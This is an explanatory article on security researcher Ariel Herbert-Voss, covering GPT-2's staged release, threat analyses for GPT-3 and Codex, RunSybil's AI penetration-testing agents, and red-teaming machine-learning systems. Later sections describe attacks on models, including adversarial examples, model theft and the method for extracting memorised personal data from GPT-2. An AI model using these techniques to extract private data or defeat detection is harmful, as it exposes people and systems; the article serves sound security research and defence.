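# Ariel Herbert-Voss on AI misuse, release strategy and AI offensive security

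## Herbert-Voss's work, from Harvard and OpenAI to RunSybil

Ariel (Ari) Herbert-Voss is a computer security researcher whose work combines hacking and artificial intelligence. He joined OpenAI in 2019 and co-wrote several of its early papers on the risks of language models. He also co-founded the AI Village, a part of the hacker conference DEF CON devoted to AI security. Since 2023 he has led RunSybil, a company that customers hire to hack their systems with AI agents and find the flaws.

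Much of Herbert-Voss's career is publicly known only because he has described it. The fullest account is Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, which draws on an interview with him. Conference biographies and investors' announcements add a little. Five research papers add more, because their bylines and contribution notes were written at the time of the work, and in a few places they complicate the later accounts.

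### Some security vocabulary

A dental practice might have a website where patients can view their X-rays. Suppose the site checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the X-ray belongs to that visitor. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is a working method of using it, such as a small program that collects every patient's X-rays.

How much the practice should worry depends on who might attack it. A *threat model* describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and where they would strike. An extortion gang has time and money and would probably go for the whole patient database, while a bored teenager might be content to deface the front page. The term recurs throughout Herbert-Voss's work. He helped write threat models for OpenAI's language models, and he criticizes much of the research on attacking AI for using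 unrealistic ones.

*Red teaming* means attacking one's own system, or a client's with permission, to find its weaknesses before attackers do. A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a running system, followed by a report of the findings. Human experts usually do this work, and it is slow and expensive enough that most companies pay for it only once or twice a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security with AI agents* (2026). A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. SiliconANGLE says these outsiders pick the easy bugs for quick money. Both criticisms closely match RunSybil's sales pitch, so they deserve some scepticism.

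A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text and code. The receptionist could use one to answer patients' emails, and a fraudster could use the same one to impersonate the practice by email. Often the developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access through an API, a connection that lets customers' programs send requests to the model. The developer can then watch for abuse and cut a customer off. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it.

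An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal by itself. An agent working for the dental practice could log in as a test patient, try the pages one by one, notice the problem with the X-rays and write it up. The extortion gang could use an agent to do nearly all the same things.

### From Harvard to OpenAI

Herbert-Voss was a doctoral student at Harvard when he first heard of OpenAI. According to Goldman, he was studying machine learning and ways to make algorithms more efficient. The biography for Herbert-Voss's DEF CON talk *Don't Red Team AI Like a Chump* lists his fields more specifically as adversarial machine learning (the study of how to deliberately make learning systems fail), cybersecurity and mathematical optimisation. It also lists affiliations with the MIT Media Lab and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre.

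In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Herbert-Voss told Goldman that he saw at once that it "changes everything about the economics" of running a cyber campaign. His remark is about cost, since people could already write fraudulent emails themselves but a text generator makes it cheaper to write thousands of them. OpenAI had a similar worry. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recall in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company's first post on GPT-2 raised the possibility of cheaper disinformation campaigns.

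He sent a couple of hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy and later a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic. By his account, both men shared his concern about misuse and asked him to do security research at OpenAI. Goldman's article doesn't describe the demonstrations or include comment from Altman or Clark, so the episode relies on Herbert-Voss's recollection.

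He also told Goldman that he dropped out of Harvard because he had become convinced that larger models with more data and computing power would have powerful new capabilities. His bylines suggest that he left more gradually. Solaiman and colleagues still list him at Harvard in their revised report of November 2019, and a paper of December 2020 gives both OpenAI and Harvard as his affiliations. InfoconDB's *Ariel Herbert-Voss*, an undated speaker biography, also describes him as both a senior research scientist at OpenAI and a Harvard doctoral student. These affiliations are consistent with his starting at OpenAI in 2019, but he probably either started late in the year or worked on the GPT-2 report before joining the staff.

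### The job at OpenAI

Descriptions of the job vary. Goldman calls him OpenAI's first security *research* hire in the body of her article, which the headline shortens to "first security hire". The missing word matters a little because a company's security staff normally guard its own computers, whereas everything on record about Herbert-Voss concerns how the models themselves might fail or be used by an attacker. Black Hat, a series of security conferences at which he gave a keynote in April 2026, introduced him as OpenAI's first research scientist to work on algorithmic exploits for large language models, and said he led the red teaming for the releases of GPT-3 and Codex.

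*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Its closing list of contributions credits Herbert-Voss alone with "the threat analysis of malicious use". This is good evidence because his colleagues wrote it at the time, with no company of his to promote. The credit comes close to Black Hat's description, but a threat analysis sets out who might attack and how, whereas a red team attempts the attack.

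Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether it would suggest malicious software packages or help to write fraudulent emails, and they consulted professional threat analysts. This was recognisably red teaming, but they do not say who led it. The claim that Herbert-Voss did is plausible, but it rests on a speaker's note, which speakers usually supply themselves.

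Two further claims, with weaker support, appear in TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026), apparently a machine-written summary of an interview with him. According to the summary, he was a core researcher on GPT-3 and Codex, and he built the first system for monitoring whether OpenAI's API customers followed the terms of service. Brown and colleagues credit other people with building and training GPT-3, so "core researcher" seems overstated. He may well have built the monitoring system, but the only evidence is his own account, reported second-hand.

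He left OpenAI around 2022, after about three years. He told Goldman that by then he could see how quickly offensive hacking might develop once powerful language models became widely available, including to criminals. TBPN Digest puts it more bluntly, saying he left because OpenAI had no credible answer for what happens when bad actors get access to powerful models. It gives the example of a request to lock a file system, which he came across while reviewing anonymised outputs. The request could have been a student's exercise or preparation for extortion, and he had no way to tell which.

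The two versions are compatible, but the criticism of OpenAI should carry less weight than the rest until it appears in a better source. Both versions date from the same week of March 2026, when he was announcing a large investment in a company created to address this danger.

### RunSybil

According to Goldman, RunSybil began as a research project. Herbert-Voss founded it in 2023 with Vlad Ionescu, who had led offensive security red teams at Meta. Menlo Ventures, an investor, gives the same founding year and lists Herbert-Voss as chief executive and Ionescu as chief technology officer. RunSybil's product, an agent called Sybil, carries out continuous penetration tests on running software without a human in the loop.

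In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $40 million but did not disclose its valuation. Khosla Ventures led the round. Goldman lists the other participants as S32, Conviction, Elad Gil and the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and Menlo Ventures. SiliconANGLE counts Menlo as a separate investor and Gil among the individuals. The individual investors also included Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks; Amit Agarwal, the president of Datadog; and Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind.

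RunSybil names Cursor, Turbopuffer, Notion, Baseten and Thinking Machines Lab as customers, mostly young technology companies. It says its customers also include several major financial institutions and Fortune 500 companies, which it declined to identify. According to TBPN Digest, Herbert-Voss said some large customers want RunSybil to replace their bug bounties altogether.

The evidence from the time of the funding round on how well the product works comes from the company itself. Ionescu told Goldman that customers had found critical vulnerabilities that traditional methods had missed. RunSybil also claims 90% fewer false alarms than standard security scanners, but SiliconANGLE, which reports the figure, does not describe the test behind it. Vinod Khosla, whose firm led the round and who had also backed OpenAI in 2019, told Goldman that nobody was really knowledgeable in this field except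 people like Herbert-Voss. He may be right, but his firm's investment means this is not an independent assessment.

Herbert-Voss's business is also relevant to how we read his recent opinions. When he says that occasional testing by humans is no longer enough, he is describing the market for his product. He held related views before he had anything to sell, which makes them more credible, though there is also a problem with the early record of those views.

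### The papers, and whose opinions they hold

Most of that early record consists of papers with many authors. Besides the three on GPT-2, GPT-3 and Codex, they include two from 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for outsiders to check what AI developers claim about their systems. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that querying GPT-2 could recover passages of its training text.

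| Paper | Date | Authors | Herbert-Voss's place and affiliation | Stated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues, on the release of GPT-2 | August 2019, revised November 2019 | 15 | 5th; Harvard | Fifth "in descending order of contribution" |
| Brundage and colleagues, on checking developers' claims | April 2020 | 59 | 51st; OpenAI | None individually; order after the five lead authors is roughly by contribution |
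| Brown and colleagues, on GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31 | 12th; OpenAI | Threat analysis of malicious use |
| Carlini and colleagues, on extracting training data | December 2020 | 12 | 5th; OpenAI and Harvard | With others: research question, threat model, code to generate and verify samples, writing |
| Chen and colleagues, on Codex | July 2021 | 58 | 32nd; OpenAI | None individually |

A byline on a paper with this many authors is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks. Brundage and colleagues state in a footnote that, except for the lead authors, "inclusion as author does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report". Some of their 59 authors contributed content through a workshop or continuing discussions. On the GPT-3 paper, the authors divided the labour. One of them wrote fast code for graphics processors, and his byline is little evidence of his views on disinformation. The same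 applies to Herbert-Voss and the parts that others wrote. Others also contributed to his threat analysis, since Gretchen Krueger edited the policy sections and Clark, who led the wider analysis of ethical impacts, advised him. A paper from a company also generally has to be acceptable to the company.

Herbert-Voss helped write the report that explains OpenAI's policy of releasing GPT-2 in stages, but he did not originate the policy. OpenAI decided in February 2019 to hold back the larger versions of the model, and by his own account he got in touch only after GPT-2 had come out.

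The extraction paper's contribution notes credit him and five others with posing the research question and framing the threat model, in which an outsider can query the language model and see the probability it assigns to a given text but cannot inspect its internals. His talks and interviews are better sources for opinions that are his alone.

Subject to those cautions, Herbert-Voss has taken positions on misuse, testing and automated hacking. He and his co-authors hold that a developer should ask which attackers would want to use a language model and could do so successfully, and should release the model in stages while watching what happens. He argues in his own name that anyone who red-teams an AI system should attack the whole system, above all the pipeline that processes its data, and not just the algorithm. He also argues that AI now lets attacks run continuously without people, so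 defenders have to test their own systems continuously.

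## Misuse of language models and the case for releasing them in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes but published only the smallest in February 2019. Researchers at the time usually released a trained model with the paper describing it, so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI instead released the larger versions one by one over nine months. Publishing a model in steps and studying the effects between them is called *staged release*. Solaiman and colleagues, including Herbert-Voss, explained the reasons for it and described the results.

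| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | First post and paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report; a template agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Revised report |

Parameters are the numbers adjusted during a model's training. A model with more of them generally writes better, which also makes it more useful to fraudsters. Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, so OpenAI wanted to learn what it could from each size before releasing the next. Between releases, it could look for misuse of the model already released and work on ways to detect its output, while a few outsiders examined the version still held back.

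The plan assumed that the smaller model would be a useful guide to the larger one and that nobody else would publish an equivalent in the meantime.

Outside researchers at Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and those at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Oregon tested the model for bias, and those at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

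### The evidence OpenAI gathered

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked readers to judge news articles. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI's August 2019 post *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. To imitate a real disinformation team, a person periodically chose which generated samples to show. The 72% therefore measures GPT-2 together with a human editor, and we can learn little from it about how much labour the model would save.

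For the November report, the Cornell team compared model sizes. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The full model was twice the size of the 774-million-parameter one but scored only 0.19 points higher, which OpenAI took as a reason to release it. This is probably the best example of the staged process informing a decision.

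The results on detection were less comforting. Solaiman and colleagues first tried a simple classifier based on which words and word pairs a text contains. On freely sampled text, it was right about 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. A detector built on a language model was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model. OpenAI thought a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use.

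An accuracy of 95% is too low because it produces too many false alarms. If a social network screens a million posts, of which a thousand are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds catches 950 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,950 posts by people. At 99.9%, the false alarms fall to 999, about one for every correct catch. OpenAI concluded that detectors needed support from human judgement and other information about a post, such as the account behind it.

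Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism *fine-tuned* GPT-2 (trained it further on a smaller collection of texts) using material from white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors performed poorly on this text, although they could give an expert grounds for suspicion. The researchers showed that specialists could use GPT-2 this way, but they did not test whether any extremist group wanted to or whether the propaganda would have persuaded anyone.

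OpenAI also looked for actual misusers, and Solaiman and colleagues sorted them into three groups by skill and resources. The lowest group has little of either, and its members may be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle group can build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The highest group is "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

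OpenAI found people in the lower tiers discussing misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, but it found no misuse. The discussion had declined by May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. State-sponsored groups are a more serious threat, but they don't discuss their plans on public forums, so these findings offer less reassurance about them.

### Recommendations on publication

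Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations to other AI developers. The first was to build frameworks for weighing the benefits of publishing against the harms, because the team had found this hard to do. The second was to let outsiders help assess risk before publication, for example through legal agreements that give researchers early access. The third was to set up communication channels between organisations, since laboratories usually keep results private until they publish, which makes it hard to coordinate on what to hold back.

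These recommendations are about process. They don't specify how much danger justifies withholding a model, or what finding would have led OpenAI to stop at 774 million parameters. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan, but it gave no threshold.

### GPT-3 and Codex

Herbert-Voss's threat analysis in the GPT-3 paper takes the same approach further. Brown and colleagues use a standard method from computer security, in which they identify threats, estimate the likelihood and potential damage of each, and combine the two estimates. They consider what someone could do with the model, who might do it, and whether it would be worth the effort.

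The models' capabilities gave reason for concern. Two of Herbert-Voss's co-authors, Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell, ran the paper's tests of whether people could tell machine-written news articles of about 200 words from human ones. The 621 participants, all in the United States, were split into groups that judged articles from models of different sizes. Those who saw GPT-3's articles were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

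However, since the initial burst of discussion about GPT-2, OpenAI had seen few experiments on the forums it watched and no successful deployments. The discussion had tended to follow press coverage. The company also consulted professional threat analysts about state-sponsored groups, and they saw no discernible change in operations that might have benefited from language models.

Incentives offer an explanation. Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or install malicious software, is popular because it is cheap and easy. A language model could make it cheaper, but only if the output is reliable. Brown and colleagues consider a disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time and produces nonsense 1% of the time. Someone still has to read everything it writes to catch the nonsense, which limits how far the operation can grow.

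This is a more restrained view than Herbert-Voss's recollection to Goldman that GPT-2 changed "everything about the economics" of a cyber campaign. The two views are consistent if he meant where the technology was heading. In 2020 he and his colleagues saw no immediate threat from low- and mid-skilled attackers, but they expected researchers eventually to build models reliable enough to attract more interest from them.

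Chen and colleagues examined whether Codex, a model for writing programs, could help directly with hacking. They found that it was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could supply components. It struggled to write code for injection attacks, which insert malicious commands into a website or computer system, but had no trouble writing code to encrypt every file in a folder.

Codex was also bad at finding vulnerabilities. Even rudimentary scanners did better, and the testers found no case in which it outperformed them. They concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". But they expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding flaws that depend on what a program is for, such as a missing check on who may see a record. The dental practice with the exposed X-rays has this kind of flaw, which simple scanners tend to miss.

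Codex could do harm without any attacker. Chen and colleagues had it generate about 30,000 samples of code to set up encryption and counted those with settings that experts agree are unsafe, such as keys that are too short. A significant fraction were clearly insecure. Models with about ten times as many parameters were not reliably better, which suggests that Codex learned the problem from insecure public code and that increasing model size alone might not fix it.

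All these judgements were about the models of 2019 to 2021, and the one about vulnerabilities is now badly out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and David Lie report in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous leading model.

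### Was OpenAI right to hold GPT-2 back?

Many researchers thought in 2019 that GPT-2 was too weak to justify the concern. The argument was that people had lived with Photoshop for decades and had learned not to trust every picture. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient in reply to an open letter asking OpenAI to publish the model, answered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

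Later evidence supports the critics on GPT-2 itself. The full model had been public for six months when Brown and colleagues reported no successful deployments by the low- and mid-skilled actors they watched. Monitoring forums would miss a careful attacker, but if GPT-2 had made disinformation much cheaper to produce, some of these actors would probably have used it. OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019, though, and the drawback of waiting was fairly small: most researchers had to work with a weaker model for nine months.

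A second objection was that withholding the model could not work because others would build it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. Within days of OpenAI's August post, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published their own version of the full-size model. When OpenAI released its full-size model in November, it acknowledged in *GPT-2* (2019) that larger models had already come out, but said it had kept to its schedule to give others a test case of a complete staged release.

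By then, the delay was useful only as practice. It had been more useful earlier because some other developers had also chosen to wait. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, held back a large conversational model based on GPT-2, and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar text generator. Voluntary restraint delayed access to such models by some months, until someone declined to take part.

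A developer can also lose control of its release schedule. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, the first author of the GPT-2 report, describes how this happened to Stability AI. In 2022 the company first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days.

The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI itself decided how dangerous its product was, which outsiders could examine it and when the risk had become acceptable. Researchers who depend on a company for early access have a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results with less fear of losing access.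 Developers would still have to submit to the board voluntarily or be required to by law. OpenAI's 2019 partnerships were backed by neither an independent board nor a law.

### The request to lock a file system

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its API instead of publishing the model's parameters. It could therefore act on abuse as it appeared, and no longer had to settle every question of misuse before release. Herbert-Voss's story of the request to lock a file system, as TBPN Digest reports it, illustrates the limits of this arrangement, because he could not tell whether the request came from a student or an extortionist. The findings on Codex make the story plausible, since an OpenAI model of the period could easily encrypt files, a potentially harmful task.

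Misuse is hard to screen for partly because malicious requests can be rare and look the same as legitimate ones. Suppose that one in a thousand people who ask for such code intends extortion, and that the extortionists word their requests just as the students do. After reading a request, a reviewer would still put the chance of extortion at one in a thousand. A better filter would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. Refusing everybody would turn away 999 legitimate users for each criminal.

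Information about intent has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the customer's other requests, the volume of use or a check of who the customer is. Herbert-Voss was looking at anonymised material, so he may have lacked much of this context. His example is therefore good evidence against judging requests in isolation, but weaker evidence against monitoring in general. The drawback of gathering more context is closer surveillance of customers who have done nothing wrong.

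According to TBPN Digest, he also compared blocking bad actors one at a time to whack-a-mole. A banned user can open another account or divide a job among several accounts. Bans are therefore not a complete defence, though they can still slow attackers down and make attacks harder. Chen and colleagues thought that monitoring and rate limits could manage the threat from Codex in the near term, but warned that these measures might not keep pace with more capable models.

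A developer can partly avoid judging intent by asking how much the answer would add to what an attacker already has. Code that encrypts files is easy to find, and honest people use it for backups, so refusing to write it achieves little. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw would add much more, whoever asks for it. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) makes a related distinction, labelling 1,554 prompts by consensus as requests for either an executable weapon or security knowledge. The request for file-encrypting code is hard to classify even this way, because the same working program can be a weapon or a classroom exercise.

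### Claude Mythos Preview and the arguments of 2019

Herbert-Voss made these remarks in March 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic staged the release by limiting who could use the model, whereas OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release by model size. Selecting users by identity also reduced the problem of intent.

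The case for delaying release is stronger here than it was for GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI used the delay to study a diffuse danger that it could not fix, and its detectors remained too inaccurate to rely on. A software company that learns of a specific flaw can repair it, which stops attackers with the same model from using that flaw on updated systems. But organisations inside the programme benefit first. Schneier and Lie point out that medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks' software may be fixed later, and that an attacker with expertise in one of those fields could gain a great deal from such a model.

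It is also harder to argue that Mythos was too weak to justify withholding it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, opposes general limits on open-weight models and sees the alarm over Mythos as a repeat of the alarm over GPT-2. But in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), he grants that the danger to computer systems is far more tangible this time.

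How long a delay can last still depends on how soon others can replicate the capability. Lambert says that capabilities developed in closed laboratories are usually reproduced in the open 6 to 18 months later, and considers that gap a blessing. Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If the same is true of the model's abilities more widely, the head start is shorter than it appears.

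The objection to developers judging the danger of their own models still applies. Anthropic reported that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time. It did not publish the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output, which outsiders would need to judge whether the model is reliable or the reported findings were only its best results. Schneier and Lie accept that Anthropic appears to be acting responsibly, but they object to a private company deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. They ask for independent audits, compulsory disclosure of overall performance and funded access for academic researchers. The GPT-2 report had recommended shared risk analysis as a voluntary practice seven years earlier.

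On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Once the model was open to the public, Anthropic could no longer rely on having chosen each user. As with the file-locking request, a professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words. If the safeguards mistake a tester for a criminal, sending the request to a weaker model does less harm than a ban would, because the tester still gets an answer, though perhaps not one good enough for the job.

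## Testing AI by attacking the whole system, not only the model

Anthropic's safeguards aim to stop people from using a model to attack something else. People can also attack an AI system itself, for example to get spam past a filter or to get through a door with a face-recognition lock. Herbert-Voss studied this problem before he joined OpenAI, and his advice shifted in emphasis between 2018 and 2019.

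Herbert-Voss began with attacks on the model itself. *Machine Learning Model Hardening For Fun and Profit* (Herbert-Voss, 2018) described four that an attacker can carry out just by sending queries to a model and reading its answers. *Adversarial examples* are inputs altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. *Model inversion* uses the answers to reconstruct training data, such as a named person's face. In *model theft*, an attacker collects enough answers to train a close copy. An attacker can also exploit *memorisation*, in which a model stores passages from its training data, to extract details such as a credit card number.

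He advised developers to give users as little information as possible, add noise to the model's predictions, limit the number of queries and combine the answers of several models. Even then, an attacker could steal the training data by guessing the password to the computer that stores it.

### Why attacks on the algorithm are often unrealistic

In the abstract for his August 2019 DEF CON talk, *Don't Red-Team AI Like a Chump*, Herbert-Voss wrote that most of the popular attacks on AI target the algorithm and neglect the system around it. He considered this threat model unrealistic, and his main examples were face detection and self-driving cars. He recommended that testers primarily target the data-processing pipeline, which collects data, prepares it and feeds it to the model.

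To make an adversarial example, a researcher typically calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. A person looking at an altered photo of a chihuahua still sees a chihuahua, but the model may label it a blueberry muffin. The calculation is easiest with a full copy of the model, and the method assumes that the attacker controls every pixel. Outside the laboratory, attackers often have neither a full copy of the model nor control of every pixel.

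The abstract names its two cases without working through them, but a car can illustrate the point. Someone could put a carefully designed pattern on a stop sign so that cars misread it, but the pattern would have to work from many distances and angles, in rain and in sunlight. Someone who only wants to cause a crash could cover or remove the sign. The pattern is worth the effort only if the sign has to look normal to people.

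Face recognition systems give an attacker more parts to attack. Harang (2019), who spoke about hacking such systems at the AI Village that year, describes two models. The first finds the face in a picture, and the second converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system stores a labelled embedding for each person it should recognise. When somebody stands in front of the camera, the system computes a new embedding and finds the nearest stored one.

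Suppose the dental practice puts a lock of this kind on its medicine cupboard. A plausible attacker is a former assistant who wants to steal sedatives and sell them. This person knows the building and the staff and can stand in front of the camera, but has no copy of the model and no training in machine learning.

| Route | What the former assistant needs | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wear a pattern that makes the model see a dentist | A copy of the model or many attempts at the camera, plus expert help | Weeks of work, with a fair chance of failure |
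| Get a new face added to the stored list | A colleague's password, or a colleague who doesn't ask questions | Perhaps an afternoon |
| Use the face already on the list | A practice that forgot to delete it | Nothing |

A tester who looked only at the algorithm would try the first route and might report that the lock is secure. The practice would learn more if the tester also checked who can edit the list and whether anyone takes people off it when they leave.

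Harang (2019) took the criticism in good humour. In *BSides/AI Village slide decks*, he recommended Herbert-Voss's talk to his readers for its treatment of whole systems and admitted, "I am, arguably, red-teaming like a chump".

The argument is weaker where the input is a file. A criminal who wants to get malicious software past a scanner controls every byte of it, and may be able to buy the scanner and test variations at home. The algorithm could well be the easiest target in that case. At a US National Academies workshop, the researcher Nicolas Papernot argued more broadly that every step of a machine-learning pipeline offers opportunities for attack, including the training data and the model. The talk is therefore best read as advice to compare routes before choosing one. Academic researchers have since made similar complaints about their own field, saying that real attackers mostly use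 simple tactics and that papers often assume more access than an attacker would have.

### Attacks on working systems

A year after the DEF CON talk, Herbert-Voss (2020), by then at OpenAI, presented a year's research on real attacks in the Black Hat talk *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning*. The attacks affected recommendation engines, trading platforms, email filters, face recognition and malware detection. According to his biography for the talk, he also periodically ran trainings on the subject.

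A summary by the security company Veracode describes Twitter bots that posted messages to influence cryptocurrency trading systems, and click farms that raised products' ratings. In another case, attackers published fake apps in an Android store to record how people behave, then trained a model to imitate that behavior and avoid fraud detection. These attackers manipulated or collected data, and nothing in the summary suggests that they calculated pixel changes.

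The defences he recommended were also simple. A company can restrict which inputs its system accepts, as the cryptocurrency firm did when it switched to a list of approved sources. It can check one source of data against another, and it can round the numbers it shows users, because precise outputs make a model easier to copy. According to Veracode, Herbert-Voss saw about 85% fewer attacks when companies followed all three recommendations, and rounding reduced the ability to reverse-engineer one model by 60%. Veracode does not explain how he measured either figure, so both are hard to rely on.

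A second source of data helps most when it differs from the first. By Herbert-Voss's figures, using two cameras cut false positives in face recognition by about 75%, and the benefit grew as the cameras moved further apart. If one camera wrongly accepts a stranger once in 100 attempts, a lock that requires two cameras to agree would do so once in 10,000 attempts if their errors were independent, a reduction of 99%. A reduction of 75% means 25 wrong acceptances in 10,000 attempts. The cameras therefore make many of the same mistakes, presumably because they capture nearly the same image.

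Other security teams began working in a similar way. In its 2023 slides for AI Village, Google tells testers of machine-learning systems to treat everything as in scope, follow an attack from end to end and assume that attackers behave "rationally and economically".

### Drawing training data out of a model

In December 2020 Carlini and colleagues, including Herbert-Voss, published their attack on GPT-2, which made the model itself leak its training text. GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, but a model with such a small gap can still have stored a few passages word for word. Many researchers had assumed that large models would not leak in this way, because memorisation usually goes with *overfitting*, in which the gap is large.

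Some memorisation is harmless. A model has to remember how to spell, and GPT-2 could recite a standard software licence that appears in thousands of places. Carlini and colleagues therefore count how many training documents contain a passage. They call a passage *k-eidetic memorised* if an outsider can get the model to generate it and it appears in at most *k* of those documents. A smaller *k* is more worrying, because a phone number that appears on a single web page is much more likely to be one its owner didn't mean to spread than a number that appears on many.

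The attack first generates a lot of text and then, without access to the training data, looks for the passages the model is most likely to have memorised. The researchers had GPT-2 write 200,000 samples in each of three ways: with no prompt, with extra randomness at the start, and from a few words taken from the internet.

A natural measure is *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives each successive word a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if the probability is one hundredth, it is 100. Memorised text should have a low perplexity, but so does repetitive text, such as "I love you" repeated fifty times. The team ranked ordinary output by perplexity alone and inspected 100 samples, of which only 9 were memorised.

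The researchers improved on this by comparing GPT-2 with another tool that recognises predictable text, such as a file-compression program. Repeated phrases are easy to predict without memorisation, and they also compress to almost nothing. If GPT-2 easily predicts a passage that the compression program can't shrink much, the passage was probably in its training data. Using this comparison and prompts from the internet, the researchers found that 67 of 100 samples were memorised. Comparing GPT-2 with its smallest version worked better for finding rare material, turning up 13 random-looking strings where the compression program turned up one.

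The team examined 1,800 candidates from 18 combinations of methods and confirmed 604 as memorised, with help from OpenAI staff who checked them against the training data. Many were news stories, licences or error logs, but 46 contained the names of people outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One sample included the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document. Some of the recovered text was no longer on its original web page.

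The 604 passages came from 600,000 samples, a rate of about 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues call this a very loose lower bound because they inspected so few samples.

Larger models memorised more. The team found a training document that repeated some web links many times and others only a few times, and tested whether three sizes of GPT-2 could reproduce them. The largest model reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, the medium-sized model about half of these, and the smallest none. All three had trained on the same data, so the result is good evidence that size affects memorisation. But it comes from one unusual document, and the threshold of 33 may not apply elsewhere.

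### Does the extraction attack contradict the talk?

Herbert-Voss told testers in 2019 to look beyond the algorithm, and in 2020 he helped show that a model can leak its training data. The two positions overlap. The extraction attack has a realistic threat model, since some customers of commercial models could send queries and see probabilities, and the leak starts in the data pipeline. Pastebin, a site where people post text that sometimes includes other people's personal details, was the 12th most common source in GPT-2's training data. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from that data, but not repetition within a document.

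Several of the proposed defences therefore apply before training. Developers can choose sources more carefully, filter out personal details and remove repeated passages, though Carlini and colleagues expect some private data to get through. *Differential privacy* adds noise during training to give a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the model. Herbert-Voss had called it the most reliable method of hardening a model in 2018. But it makes training slower and models less accurate, and it is hard to apply to web text because one person's details may appear on several pages. The paper also recommends screening a model's output and auditing it with attacks like these.

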